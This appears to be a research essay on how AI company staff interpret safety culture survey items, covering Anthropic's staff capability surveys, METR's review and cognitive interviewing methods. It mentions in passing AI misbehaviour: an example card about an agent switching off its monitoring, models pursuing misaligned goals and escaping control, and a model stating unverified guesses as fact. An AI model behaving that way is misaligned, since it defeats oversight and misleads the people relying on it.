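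In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured how often two people have the same concept in mind when they use the same word. They recruited 1,799 people online and gave each of them one animal or one American politician to compare with 36 pairs of others. Someone given "finch", for example, had to say whether a finch was more like a whale or a penguin. Each pair came up twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they were not guessing. A statistical model then sorted people into groups with similar patterns of answers. The chance that two randomly chosen people belonged to the same group ranged from about 14% to 70% depending on the animal, and from 13% to 33% depending on the politician.

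The same kind of figure can be calculated for readings of "safety". The chance that two randomly chosen employees share a reading is the sum of the squares of the fractions of staff who have each reading. Suppose that 40% of a company's staff think of content moderation, 30% of reliability, 20% of misuse and 10% of catastrophic misalignment. The chance is then 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 30%, even though content moderation is the most common reading.

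The participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each of their answers. Marti and colleagues found that they tended to guess about two thirds, whether the true figure was close to zero or as high as 80%. Most people thought they were in the majority even when almost nobody agreed with them. This would explain why so few of the telephone respondents asked for help.

The percentages don't apply directly to AI companies. People with different concepts can still give the same survey answer, just as two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still point to the same bird. The participants were also strangers, whereas colleagues talk every day and may share a meaning. But sharing a meaning with close colleagues could make the overconfidence worse. An alignment researcher whose whole team uses "safety" in one way has little reason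 to suspect that other teams use it differently.

### Who the item is about

Employees who agree on the hazard may still have different people in mind. Survey researchers call the person or group that an item concerns its referent. In "we act quickly on safety concerns", the referent could be the respondent's team, senior management, the company or even the AI industry. The launch-date item states that safety is never sacrificed but doesn't name a referent, so respondents must decide who might sacrifice it.

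The school survey had two versions of every item, one about the respondent ("I have a reflective attitude towards my own actions") and one about the school ("In this school everyone has..."). Researchers often prefer the second version for studying organisations, but it gave respondents more chances to make mistakes. One teacher answered an item about everyone in the school by describing only their own habits. Another wondered whether "everyone" meant the management or the team, assumed it meant the principal, and disagreed with the item. Many forgot the administrative and technical staff.

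Managers overlooked themselves when answering. One principal completely disagreed that people at the school gathered information on their own performance, because only one of 55 staff had ever requested an appraisal. The principal did not consider whether principals did so. At a school with two sites, a middle manager who worked at both answered for both, while the teachers answered for their own site. Staff at Google DeepMind could have similar trouble with "the company", which might mean Google DeepMind or all of Google.

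Faddar and colleagues made 1,200 assessments, one for each person, item and stage. In 360 of them, or 30%, the respondent's thinking differed at least partly from what the survey's developers had intended. The sample was small, and the study was not designed to estimate how common such problems are. But the problems occurred even after experts had reviewed the survey and its developers had piloted it with school staff.

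Seniority affected whom respondents had in mind more than how they understood the words. Principals struggled with difficult terms just as other staff did, but they included different people in their answers. At an AI developer, the hazard employees think of may therefore depend mostly on their team, while whom they judge may depend more on their rank. An executive and a junior researcher could both be thinking of misaligned models and still disagree because the executive is judging the staff and the researcher is judging the executives.

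With four possible hazards and four possible groups to judge, a single item can become sixteen different questions. Replacing "safety" with "preventing catastrophic misalignment" would still leave four questions, one for each group. A respondent could truthfully think that their own team is careful, management is hasty, the company is better than its rivals and the industry is reckless.

Sometimes no single answer fits, even when it is clear what the question refers to. One principal ticked both "agree" and "disagree" because he or she saw one group of staff that reflected critically on its work and another that didn't. An online form probably wouldn't have allowed both. An AI company employee who sees one careful department and one careless one may settle for "neither agree nor disagree", which looks the same as having no opinion.

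### Editing an answer out of fear or loyalty

Even if employees understand an item as intended, they may not report what they think. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) discusses why AI company staff might hold back from outside reviewers who check whether a company keeps its safety promises. Staff may fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, want to protect their pay, or think that speaking up won't change anything. Those with confidentiality agreements may worry about breaking them. Evidence that a company knew about a danger and did nothing could also be used against it in court.

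Employees can also censor themselves out of loyalty, without any threat. Homewood and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were willing to act dishonestly as a group when they shared the rewards, and suggest that a model launch or a rise in the company's value could work as a shared reward. An employee may also believe that the company is more careful than its competitors, and not want to give critics a bad survey result to quote. The paper draws on studies of auditing and other fields. It gives good reasons to expect self-censorship at AI developers but does not measure it.

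It recommends anonymous surveys, among other remedies. These should help, but only if employees believe the surveys are anonymous, and a respondent who gives their team, job level and years of service may be easy to identify. Some AI company employees clearly care about being named. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies not to retaliate against people who go public about risks. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that about half of the signatories were anonymous.

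OpenAI gave staff a more recent reason for caution in the autumn of 2026, when it fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company confirmed the firings on 1 October. All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

The researchers say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outsiders. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he says OpenAI cited how he communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing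 any of its intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had needed the access for earlier work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI rejects this version. It says an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." OpenAI told NPR that each researcher had violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

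The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, but survey answers depend on what the remaining employees believe. Wang wrote that the message to them was that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". The three also warned that the dismissals were discouraging former colleagues from speaking freely. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and there are no published figures on whether it is true. Employees who accept OpenAI's explanation may not change their answers. Others may give higher scores than they believe the company deserves, or skip the questions, and a few may be angry enough to give lower ones.

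The dismissals could also change how people understand the questions. An OpenAI engineer who used to associate "safety concerns" with outages might now think of the Hugging Face investigation. If the company's scores changed after October 2026, it would be hard to tell how much was due to fear and how much to employees interpreting the questions differently.

### Why a guarded answer can look like a different reading

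Suppose two companies each ask 100 employees whether they agree that "we act quickly on safety concerns". At the first, everyone thinks of misaligned models and disagrees with the statement, but half are afraid to say so and tick "agree". At the second, nobody is afraid and everyone answers honestly. Half think of misaligned models and disagree, while the other half think of content filters and agree. Both companies get 50 "agree" and 50 "disagree" answers, so nobody could tell the companies apart from those answers alone.

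Adding more items doesn't necessarily help. In the earlier model of a ten-item survey, each answer was the sum of an opinion, q_i, and random noise, e_ij. Editing adds a third term, b_i:

x_ij = q_i + b_i + e_ij

The new term, b_i, is how far person *i* shifts their answers out of fear or loyalty. If each person shifts all their answers by about the same amount, only the sum of opinion and shift, q_i + b_i, affects the results. A frightened employee with an opinion of 2 and a shift of 2 gives the same answers, apart from noise, as a candid colleague with an opinion of 4. The correlations between items and Cronbach's alpha are also the same however the sum divides between opinion and shift.

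Fear probably affects answers to some survey items more than others. Employees may be candid about the quality of their testing tools but guarded about their managers. Higher ratings for managers than for tools would be only weak evidence of fear, because employees might be thinking of different hazards when they answer the two sets of questions, or might have good managers and bad tools.

A "don't know" answer is also hard to interpret. Faddar and colleagues found that some people chose it because they couldn't understand the item, and others chose it despite having relevant information and an opinion. In a safety culture survey, the option would also appeal to people who know the answer but don't want to give it.

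A company that confuses the two explanations will probably choose the wrong remedy. Stronger anonymity might bring out the hidden criticism at the first company but would change nothing at the second, where everyone is already candid. Rewriting the item to name misaligned models would reveal the problem at the second company but not at the first, where everyone already has misaligned models in mind and the frightened half would still tick "agree".

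Fear can also influence which reading a person chooses. An alignment researcher who is nervous about criticising the executives can take "safety" to mean content filters, which the company fixes quickly, and truthfully answer "agree".

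## What AI practitioners are known to have understood by survey questions

No published study examines how frontier AI staff understand safety culture items, so the nearest evidence comes from one set of interviews and two staff surveys. Interviewers asked software developers, mostly outside frontier AI companies, about "AI safety" and recorded what they took it to mean. Anthropic conducted both surveys among its own engineers and researchers, though neither was about safety culture. It found that some respondents had misread a question in one survey, and acknowledged that people could interpret a phrase in the other in several ways.

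### Developers who were asked about "AI safety"

For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed developers who build software on pre-trained models made by others. They might, for example, download a language model from Hugging Face and adapt it for a customer service product. The researchers contacted 667 Hugging Face users, interviewed the 13 who turned up, and added five developers from their own network. Two of the 18 gave no useful answers, which left 16.

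The researchers opened the interview with a broad question: "What are your considerations regarding AI safety, and what are your perspectives on it?" They chose the term "AI safety" because it is common in the industry, and they published three of the answers as examples. One developer described a project that checked whether a model's responses were "safe", meaning they did not break local laws or cause serious offence. Another listed jailbreaks, data theft, a critical bug introduced by pasting in a model's code, racist output and hallucination. The third mentioned privacy and whether a model's answers were supported by documents or made up.

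The first developer had content moderation in mind, and the third mostly reliability. All three connected the term with their own work. The first described "one project that I participate in", the second spoke of the most critical concerns "we have faced", and the third worked mainly on privacy and factual accuracy. This fits the idea that people first think of examples from their daily work, but the evidence is weak because the researchers picked these answers as illustrations and the interview was about the developers' projects.

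The second developer's list covers misuse, reliability and content moderation. Someone with five hazards in mind still has to tick one box, and could choose it in several ways. Suppose this developer would give an employer 5 out of 5 for handling jailbreaks, 4 for data theft, 2 for bugs, 4 for racist output and 2 for hallucination. Someone who averaged the five scores would get 3.4 and tick 3. Someone who judged the company by its weakest point would tick 2, and someone who went with the first hazard that came to mind would tick 5 if that hazard was jailbreaks. Two colleagues could therefore agree on what "safety" covers and how well the company handles each part, and still give different answers.

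Gao and colleagues concluded that the developers consistently turned "AI safety" into concrete engineering problems such as hallucinations, privacy leaks, bias and unreliability. They therefore wrote about "AI failures" instead. Their follow-up survey asked 86 people, recruited through the online platform Prolific, to rate the importance of specific failures that the interviewees had described, rather than to interpret "AI safety".

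The study cannot show how many developers associate "AI safety" with catastrophe, because it was about immediate technical harm and the researchers had defined AI failures accordingly. When participants brought up a superintelligence replacing humans, or the carbon emissions of AI, the interviewers treated this as a digression and steered them back to concrete failures. That made sense for a study of engineering practice, but the reported concerns fall under data, model behaviour, and misuse and exploitation, and a reader who saw only those headings might conclude that nobody had mentioned superintelligence. The study does not report how many participants mentioned it, and what more they would have said is unknown.

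Sixteen interviews are also too few to rule out an uncommon reading. If 10% of developers took "AI safety" to mean preventing catastrophic misalignment, the chance that none of the 16 participants did would be about 19% (0.9^16), even if the interviewers had not steered anyone.

Staff at frontier companies may well answer differently from Gao's participants, since many of them train the models that those participants only adapt. If people's work shapes how they interpret the questions, a frontier company's product engineers might answer much as Gao's participants did, but its alignment researchers probably would not. Answers to a survey sent to both groups would then reflect the whole range of interpretations.

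### Sixteen Anthropic staff and the replacement question

The clearest evidence that staff at frontier AI companies misread survey questions comes from a survey about a model's abilities. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If it could, Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk required the company to explain in writing how it had dealt with the danger of models pursuing misaligned goals. Most of the automated tests for this ability had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

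In the survey, Anthropic asked respondents whether it could turn the model into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level (L4) researcher within three months, assuming improvements in tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it such things as memory and instructions). It also asked whether the probability was over 50%. Earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users of Claude, but this time Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles.

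Eleven of the 16 said that replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Some of those five gave other answers that were hard to reconcile with this. For example, a respondent might say that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher but probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Others reported that the model made them only slightly more productive.

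Anthropic contacted all five and found that they had either misread the question, judging an easier or different threshold, or become more pessimistic on reflection. It did not publish how many fell into each group, so the number who misread it is unknown.

The question left several things open to interpretation. A "drop-in replacement" could be a model that does nearly all of a researcher's tasks, or one that a manager could treat exactly like a new employee. Respondents' forecasts would also have depended on how much scaffolding they imagined. The questionnaire asked about "modest" improvements, but Anthropic notes elsewhere in the system card that some respondents thought Opus 4.6 would already qualify with "sufficiently powerful scaffolding and tooling".

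### What METR found in the survey

Anthropic said in its February 2026 risk report that none of the survey participants believed that Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR reviewed that part of the report with access to the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one, because one of the five respondents had never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

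Anthropic may have been right about that, but finding out that someone misunderstood a question does not show how they would answer it as intended. The updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) suggested it would be more accurate to say that fifteen participants had put the chance below 50%, some only after the follow-up, and that one had not directly answered. METR dropped the objection from this version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

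METR also criticised the decision to follow up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, because employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR called this a minor issue, since nothing in the summaries suggested that anyone had applied strong pressure.

Selective follow-up can bias the result even without any pressure, because misunderstandings can go both ways. Suppose three of 16 employees would say "likely" if they understood the question as intended, and 13 would say "unlikely". Two of the three imagine a harder threshold, such as replacing a senior researcher, and tick "unlikely". Two of the 13 imagine an easier one and tick "likely". The survey then shows three "likely" answers, the correct total. If the company follows up only with those three people, it will correctly change two of their answers, but the total will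 then be one instead of three. To avoid this, the company would also have to ask the people who ticked "unlikely" what they had in mind.

The wording may also have encouraged certain answers. Anthropic titled the questionnaire "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff at the top that it would be one of the main inputs for ruling ASL-4 (AI Safety Level 4) in or out. ASL-4 is a stricter tier of Anthropic's policy, so respondents could tell which answers might have consequences for the company. The key question was in a table of capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought it plausible that this framing made staff somewhat more likely to understate what the model could do, but classed it as another minor issue and did not object to mentioning the survey's purpose. Nobody has compared these answers with answers to a neutrally worded version.

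METR considered the answer options a bigger problem. The lowest one, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", covered every probability from zero to just under 50%. The survey would have shown 16 "unlikely" answers whether all 16 employees thought the chance was 1% or all thought it was 45%, and a company trying to establish that a risk is very low needs to distinguish between the two. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage. It also recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and a fuller description of participants' experience with the model.

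Despite these criticisms, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on outside evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research after months of public use. Anthropic could veto publication of the review, but it made no redactions.

The replacement question was about capability, not safety culture. In some ways it was more precise than a safety culture item such as "we act quickly on safety concerns", because it named a job grade, a time limit and a probability, and used the company's own jargon. But it required a forecast about tools that did not exist yet, which is harder than recalling how a manager handled a complaint. The survey therefore gives no estimate of how often staff would misread safety culture items, but it does show that technical staff at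 a frontier developer can misread a question from their own employer even when an important decision depends on it.

Anthropic noticed a problem because some people's answers to different questions were inconsistent. A safety culture survey is less likely to reveal a problem this way, because employees who stick to one reading of "safety" give consistent answers.

### Later assessments of Anthropic's models

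Anthropic asked staff a similar question about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, but left out the follow-up. In the April 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that one of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four more gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months of scaffolding work. Anthropic suspected that a "clarifying dialogue" would have lowered these numbers, as it had for Opus 4.6.

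The first answers in the two surveys were similar, at five of 16 people (31%) for Opus 4.6 and five of 18 (28%) for Mythos Preview. The published results, none of 16 and five of 18, look like a sharp shift in opinion mostly because Anthropic questioned the Opus 4.6 respondents about their answers and did not question the Mythos Preview respondents. Even the first answers are not strictly comparable, since the February question asked about a probability of over 50%, and four of the people in April gave exactly 50%.

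Anthropic was also relying less on the survey by then. Its main reason for concluding that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing its researchers was that staff had used the model extensively in their daily work. The Responsible Scaling Officer made the final judgment, based on conversations with employees and observations of how they worked. People in a conversation can ask each other what they mean, but outsiders cannot check whether that happened here, and Anthropic admitted that it was hard to make the basis for the judgment clear.

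In June 2026, Anthropic supported its assessment of Claude Mythos 5 with examples of the model's failures, drawn from 886 uses by staff. In 41 of those uses, for instance, the model stated an unverified guess as fact. Anthropic took much the same approach to Mythos 5.1 in September but didn't quote individual examples. Neither assessment reports a new survey on replacing researchers, so there is no published evidence on whether METR's suggestions would have reduced misreadings.

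Staff can also understand a question and still answer it wrongly. Anthropic's technical staff had estimated that Mythos Preview multiplied their productivity by about four, compared with having no AI help. In an assessment that Anthropic printed in the September system card, METR suspected that this was too high. It had reason to, because experienced programmers in an earlier METR study had overestimated how much AI helped them with code they knew well. Asking people what they understood by "productivity" would not have corrected this error. Similarly, an employee could read "safety" exactly as a survey's designers intended and still be mistaken about how well the company handles it.

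### "Fully delegate"

In an earlier survey, conducted in August 2025, Anthropic (2025) asked 132 of its engineers and researchers how they used Claude. More than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work to it. That phrase seems simpler than "safety" or "drop-in replacement", but Anthropic acknowledged that respondents might have interpreted it in different ways. Some could have counted only tasks that needed no checking, and others could have included tasks that needed light oversight.

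Two engineers with identical expectations could give very different answers depending on which reading they chose. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* also asked staff to predict what percentage of their work they could fully delegate in 12 months, with options in 20-point bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. An engineer might expect to hand over 10% of the work without looking at the result and another 60% with a quick check. That engineer would answer 0–20% on the strict reading but 60–80% on the looser one, which counts both kinds of work for a total of 70%.

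In interviews with Anthropic, 53 of the respondents described working closely with Claude and checking its output, especially on complex or high-stakes tasks. Anthropic took this to suggest that they set a high bar for "fully delegated". That may be right, but people who thoroughly check most of their work would report a low percentage under either reading, so their habits alone do not show how they understood the phrase. Anthropic does not report how many people took it each way. Its summary of the findings nonetheless contrasts the staff's close supervision with handing off tasks that require "no verification at all", which is the strict reading.

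The survey was not anonymous, and Anthropic warned that staff might have exaggerated how much Claude helped them. This may also explain some of the answers, because an employee who wanted to please the company could choose the looser reading and report a high figure without saying anything untrue. A nervous alignment researcher could similarly answer a question about safety as if it were about content filters.

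"Fully delegate" is still easier to interpret than "safety". Its readings differ in strictness, and a stricter one can only lower the percentage or leave it unchanged, so an analyst can tell which way a mixture of readings would push the results. The readings of "safety" concern different hazards and can't be ranked by strictness. An employee who thinks of misalignment instead of content moderation might score the company higher or lower, depending on how it handles each.

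### Why worries are indirect evidence

University College London's 2026 survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers which risks worry them, about 250 times as many people as Gao interviewed. Using surveys of this kind to infer what researchers mean by "safety" requires assuming that those who worry most about a particular harm will think of that harm when they read the word.

Analysts often can't infer what employees mean by "safety" from what those employees worry about, because people can worry about something without calling it a safety issue. An alignment researcher might think a takeover by misaligned AI is unlikely and worry more about job losses, but still use "safety" only for preventing a takeover. A content policy specialist might be deeply worried about a takeover but still assume that "safety concerns" in the company's staff survey means reports of harmful output, because the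 phrase means that at work.

Questions about worries often name the hazards as well. Gao and colleagues asked their 86 survey respondents to rate a set of failures from "not important at all" to "extremely important". The ratings don't show whether a respondent who rated data leakage as extremely important regarded it as a matter of privacy, security or safety, or whether that person would have thought of it if the question had only said "safety".

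Employees' worries may still have some effect on how they interpret "safety", since a hazard someone often thinks about should come to mind more easily. To measure how much, researchers would have to ask the same employees what worries them and, separately, what they had in mind when they answered an item about "safety".

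## Cognitive interviews with AI company staff

In a cognitive interview, people answer survey items and explain how they understood them. According to Padilla and Benítez, the method grew out of two conferences that brought psychology into survey research, one in the United States in 1983 and the other in Germany in 1984. An interviewer using it at an AI developer would try to learn what employees meant by their answers, and wouldn't have to judge whether the employees were right.

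### Mapping readings before repairing items

Cognitive interviews can serve two purposes, according to University of Michigan guidelines by Cibelli Hibben and de Jong. Researchers use reparative interviews to find faults in a survey item so that its designers can fix them, and descriptive interviews to record the meanings people give to an item, without treating any of them as a mistake.

Suppose 12 of 20 employees think of content filters when they read "safety is never sacrificed to meet a launch date." If the survey's designers meant misaligned models, the item is faulty and they should reword it. If they meant content filters, the other eight answers are the faulty ones. If they never decided what they meant, they can't repair the item because they don't know what it should convey. A developer should start with descriptive interviews, which record how employees interpret the items, then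 choose the hazards it wants to ask about, and then repair the items. Descriptive interviews can also help a company interpret a survey it has already run, if it holds them before employees' interpretations have had time to change.

In *The Serendiptionnaire*, Binst and Smets (2026) revised a questionnaire to match a definition of serendipity, the experience of coming across something good by chance on platforms such as Instagram and Spotify. They held 27 interviews in three rounds of nine and revised the items after each round. Some items mentioned the respondent's "past", meaning earlier periods of their life, but one respondent thought of videos he had already seen, and another pointed out that the word could refer to history. The researchers changed one item to "something that feels nostalgic to me".

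The researchers made their last revisions after the third round of interviews, so none of the 27 people had seen the final wording. A new wording can introduce a new ambiguity, which can only be found by testing it on people who haven't seen the old one. A company revising the launch-date item should keep testing it until a round of interviews reveals nothing that needs changing.

### Choosing items and people

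Cibelli Hibben and de Jong advise keeping interviews to about an hour, and never more than 90 minutes. Discussing a questionnaire takes two to three times as long as filling it in, so a company with a long survey has to choose which items to test. The launch-date item would be a good choice, along with one item about "incidents" and one about "the safety team", since each contains a different ambiguous term. Interviewees should still see these items in their usual places in the survey. In a 2014 University of Michigan study, people interpreted questions about disability differently depending on the order of the questions.

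Interviewers should recruit a varied group of employees, and Padilla and Benítez suggest comparing groups that might differ. At an AI developer, that means people who work on content moderation, products and infrastructure, misuse, and alignment. Interviewers should also include both managers and junior staff, because rank may affect whom an employee has in mind. If the company sends its survey to lawyers and salespeople, the interviewers should talk to some of them too.

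The invitation could say that the interview is about the wording of the staff survey, that some questions concern how the company makes decisions, and that people can skip any question. This would tell people roughly what they are agreeing to discuss without raising the topic of safety. An invitation to "help us understand what staff think about AI safety" would attract people with strong views on the subject and give them time to settle on a meaning for "safety" before the interview.

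### Thinking aloud and probing

Some interviewers ask people to think aloud, saying whatever passes through their minds as they read an item and choose an answer. Because this feels strange at first, interviewers often begin with a practice task, such as asking people to count the windows in their home and describe what they picture as they count. Thinking aloud can reveal meanings that researchers would not have thought to ask about. But some people say very little, or only read the item aloud and give their answer.

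Interviewers therefore also use probes, or follow-up questions. They write some in advance and ask them in every interview, so they can compare teams. They make up others during the interview. For instance, if an engineer says "we always run the evals", the interviewer might ask which evals.

Spontaneous probes aren't enough for a word like "safety". Blair and Conrad (2011) point out in *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting* that people who can't understand a question tend to get stuck, which an interviewer will notice, while people who misunderstand it simply answer. An engineer who takes "safety" to mean avoiding outages would show no sign of difficulty, so only a probe that every interviewee hears will reliably reveal that interpretation.

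Thinking aloud may change the thoughts it is supposed to reveal. An employee who would normally tick "agree" within four seconds may consider several hazards when asked to think aloud. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong acknowledge that people probably think harder in cognitive interviews than in real surveys. They also warn that people have limited insight into why they hold their opinions, so asking them to explain an opinion can produce unreliable answers and even change the opinion.

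Researchers can avoid part of this problem by letting people complete the questionnaire silently, as they would at their desks, and interviewing them afterwards. Padilla and Benítez describe this as the usual design for validation studies. It keeps the interview from affecting the original answers, but people may forget what they were thinking or give an account that merely sounds sensible. A company could randomly assign half its interviewees to each method. If those who think aloud mention many more hazards, either talking has led them to interpret the questions more broadly or the others have forgotten some of the hazards they had in mind. If both groups mention much the same hazards, the choice of method probably isn't distorting the results much.

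Some employees may have had no hazard in mind when they answered. Blair and Conrad note that a person with a ready-made opinion may have nothing to report beyond "I just know that." Someone who decided years ago that the company was careless could disagree with the launch-date item without thinking about what "safety" meant. If an interviewer pressed that person for a meaning, they would come up with one during the interview rather than recall one from the survey.

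### A protocol for the launch-date item

The following script would take about ten minutes. The employee first answers the item, either silently or thinking aloud, and the interviewer then asks:

1. "What was going through your mind as you answered?"
2. "What were you thinking of when you read 'safety'?" (Then, once: "Anything else?")
3. "Whose decisions were you thinking about?"
4. "What example came to mind, if any? You can leave out names and details."
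5. "What would have led you to choose a different answer?"

The opening question lets the employee mention a hazard before the interviewer draws attention to the word "safety". The second is about the word itself but doesn't suggest a meaning. The third identifies whom the employee was judging.

The fourth question is about the memory behind the answer, and the words "if any" make it easy to say that there wasn't one. Padilla and Benítez reproduce part of an interview in which a similar question helped reveal why a student had disagreed with the statement "I will use science in many ways when I am an adult." Asked what situations had come to mind, the student said they didn't want a scientific career, and dismissed everyday tasks like measuring as too easy to require any knowledge of science. The student understood "use science" more narrowly than the statement's wording suggests.

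The answer to the last question shows how strictly the employee took "never". One employee might say that a single rushed release would have changed their answer, and another that it would have taken a pattern of them. Binst and Smets used a similar question about the situations in which a respondent would choose "Strongly agree".

After these questions, the interviewer could add a card sort. Each card would describe an event, such as "the model invents a legal citation" or "an agent switches off its monitoring", and the employee would pick out the ones that are safety problems. This shows how broadly the employee applies the word "safety" when prompted, which may be much more broadly than when answering the survey. The cards have to come last because they mention hazards that the employee may not have been thinking about.

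### How a leading probe plants a reading

A leading version of the second question would be "Were you thinking about catastrophic risks from misaligned AI?" An employee who had been thinking of filters might say yes to be agreeable, to finish sooner, or because it seems like the answer a thoughtful person would give.

Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*, tested the effect of leading probes in interviews about a health survey. One question asked how important it was that people are "judged by their own personal actions" and not by those of their relatives. The researchers randomly assigned some respondents to leading probes, such as whether they had thought mainly about the judgments of strangers, and others to a neutral probe, which asked whom they had pictured doing the judging. For the leading probes, the researchers deliberately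 chose interpretations that few people would have reached on their own.

In an analysis of 67 interviews, people who heard leading probes accepted the suggested interpretation over five times more often than people who heard neutral probes volunteered it. People who heard neutral probes offered a different interpretation over four times more often than those who heard leading ones. A leading probe can therefore lead people to report an interpretation they didn't have and hide their real one.

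The comparison isn't perfect, because recognising a thought when somebody describes it is easier than recalling it unaided. Some of the people who said yes may really have been thinking of strangers. The effect was also stronger among people with less education, so it could be weaker among AI researchers. But even a much weaker effect could still ruin the results. Suppose two of 20 employees were thinking of misalignment, and a leading probe persuades a third of the other 18 to say they were too. The interviewer would record eight people, and the company would believe that 40% of its interviewees had understood the item that way when only 10% had.

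### Sorting what people said

Researchers next code the interviews by assigning each employee's account to categories. Binst and Smets combined a standard checklist of problems with categories they developed while reading the transcripts. Coders working on the launch-date item could similarly start with the known readings of "safety" and add any unexpected ones. The quotations in this table are invented.

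| Code | What the employee had in mind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | Offensive, illegal or disallowed output | "The self-harm filters." |
| Reliability | Errors, leaks or failures | "That outage in March." |
| Misuse | People using the model to cause serious harm | "Whether it would help someone build a weapon." |
| Catastrophic misalignment | Large-scale harm from a model pursuing unintended goals | "Models that could get out of our control." |
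| Other | Another specific meaning, such as fairness or psychological safety | "Whether people can object without getting into trouble." |
| Broad | Harm in general | "Any way it could hurt anybody." |
| None | No particular meaning | "I just think we're a careful company." |
| Unclear | The interview doesn't settle it | "The usual evals." |

Coders should give an employee as many of the first five codes as apply. "None" and "unclear" need to be separate codes because "none" describes how the employee answered, while "unclear" means that the interviewer didn't find out. Coders should also record the referent, the kind of example, and whether the employee mentioned a hazard before or after the interviewer asked about "safety". A hazard that the employee mentioned only after seeing it on a card shouldn't count as part of their reading.

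Coders may disagree, and according to Blair and Conrad, reliability was "not especially high" in earlier studies that had people code the same interviews independently. A company can measure the problem by having two people code every interview separately, but a simple percentage of agreement can be misleading. Suppose each coder finds the misalignment reading in four of 20 interviews, but only two of those interviews are the same. They also agree on the 14 interviews where neither found it, so they agree on 16 of 20, or 80%. Two coders who each picked four interviews at random would agree 68% of the time on average. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The two coders should then discuss the disputed interviews and sharpen the definition of the code before trying again.

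Interviewers can also differ. Blair and Conrad cite research in which separate teams tested the same questionnaire and found noticeably different problems. Scripted probes reduce these differences, and so does having each interviewer talk to people from every part of the company. If one interviewer saw all the alignment researchers and another saw all the product engineers, nobody could tell whether a difference came from the employees or the interviewers.

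### How many interviews are enough

If 10% of staff read "safety" as preventing catastrophic misalignment and the company picks interviewees at random, the chance that none of *n* interviewees reads it that way is 0.9^*n*. This is 59% for five interviews, 35% for 10 and 12% for 20. The company would need 29 interviews to bring the chance below 5%.

These figures assume that the interviewer always notices the reading when it is there. Blair and Conrad's formula allows for failures. If a fraction *p* of people have a particular problem with an item, and an interview detects it in a fraction *d* of those cases, the chance of finding it at least once is

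P = 1 − (1 − dp)^n

If one in ten employees takes "safety" to mean preventing misalignment, and interviewers notice this only half the time, there is a 36% chance (0.95^20) that they won't notice it in any of 20 interviews. Getting that chance below 5% takes 59 interviews. Good probes therefore help about as much as doubling the number of interviews.

Recruiting equally from each team can also help. Suppose a company has four equal-sized teams and interviews five people from each. If the 10% of staff with the misalignment reading all work in one team, they make up 40% of it, and the chance of interviewing none of them is 0.6^5, or 8%. If they are spread evenly across the teams, the chance is 12%, the same as with random selection. Interviewing 20 people from a single team would be a bad idea, because the reading might exist only in another team.

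Blair and Conrad also ran an experiment to see how much small samples miss. They took 60 questions from established surveys and deliberately damaged the wording of each one. Ten interviewers each held nine interviews with people from around Ann Arbor, Michigan, and the 90 interviews revealed 210 different problems. The researchers repeatedly drew smaller samples from the 90 to estimate how many problems a smaller study would have found. Five interviews found an average of 47, or less than a quarter. Ten found about a third, 20 found half and 50 found 80%. Small samples were better at catching the problems that experts considered most harmful, but even samples of 80 missed a few serious ones.

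This may exaggerate how much small studies miss. Most of the interviewers had little experience with cognitive interviewing, and experienced ones might have found more problems in each conversation. Some of the 210 problems may also have been false alarms, which would keep accumulating with more interviews. But five interviews would look sufficient only if a great many of the problems were false alarms.

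Gordon Willis, who wrote a widely used manual on cognitive interviewing, has defended small samples on the grounds that interviewers aren't trying to measure how common a problem is, and that a single interview can reveal one. This is a good argument when the aim is to fix a survey question, because one engineer who takes "safety" to mean avoiding outages shows that the question allows that reading. Showing that a reading is absent is much harder. If none of 20 randomly chosen employees mentions misalignment, as many as 14% of staff could still have it in mind (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

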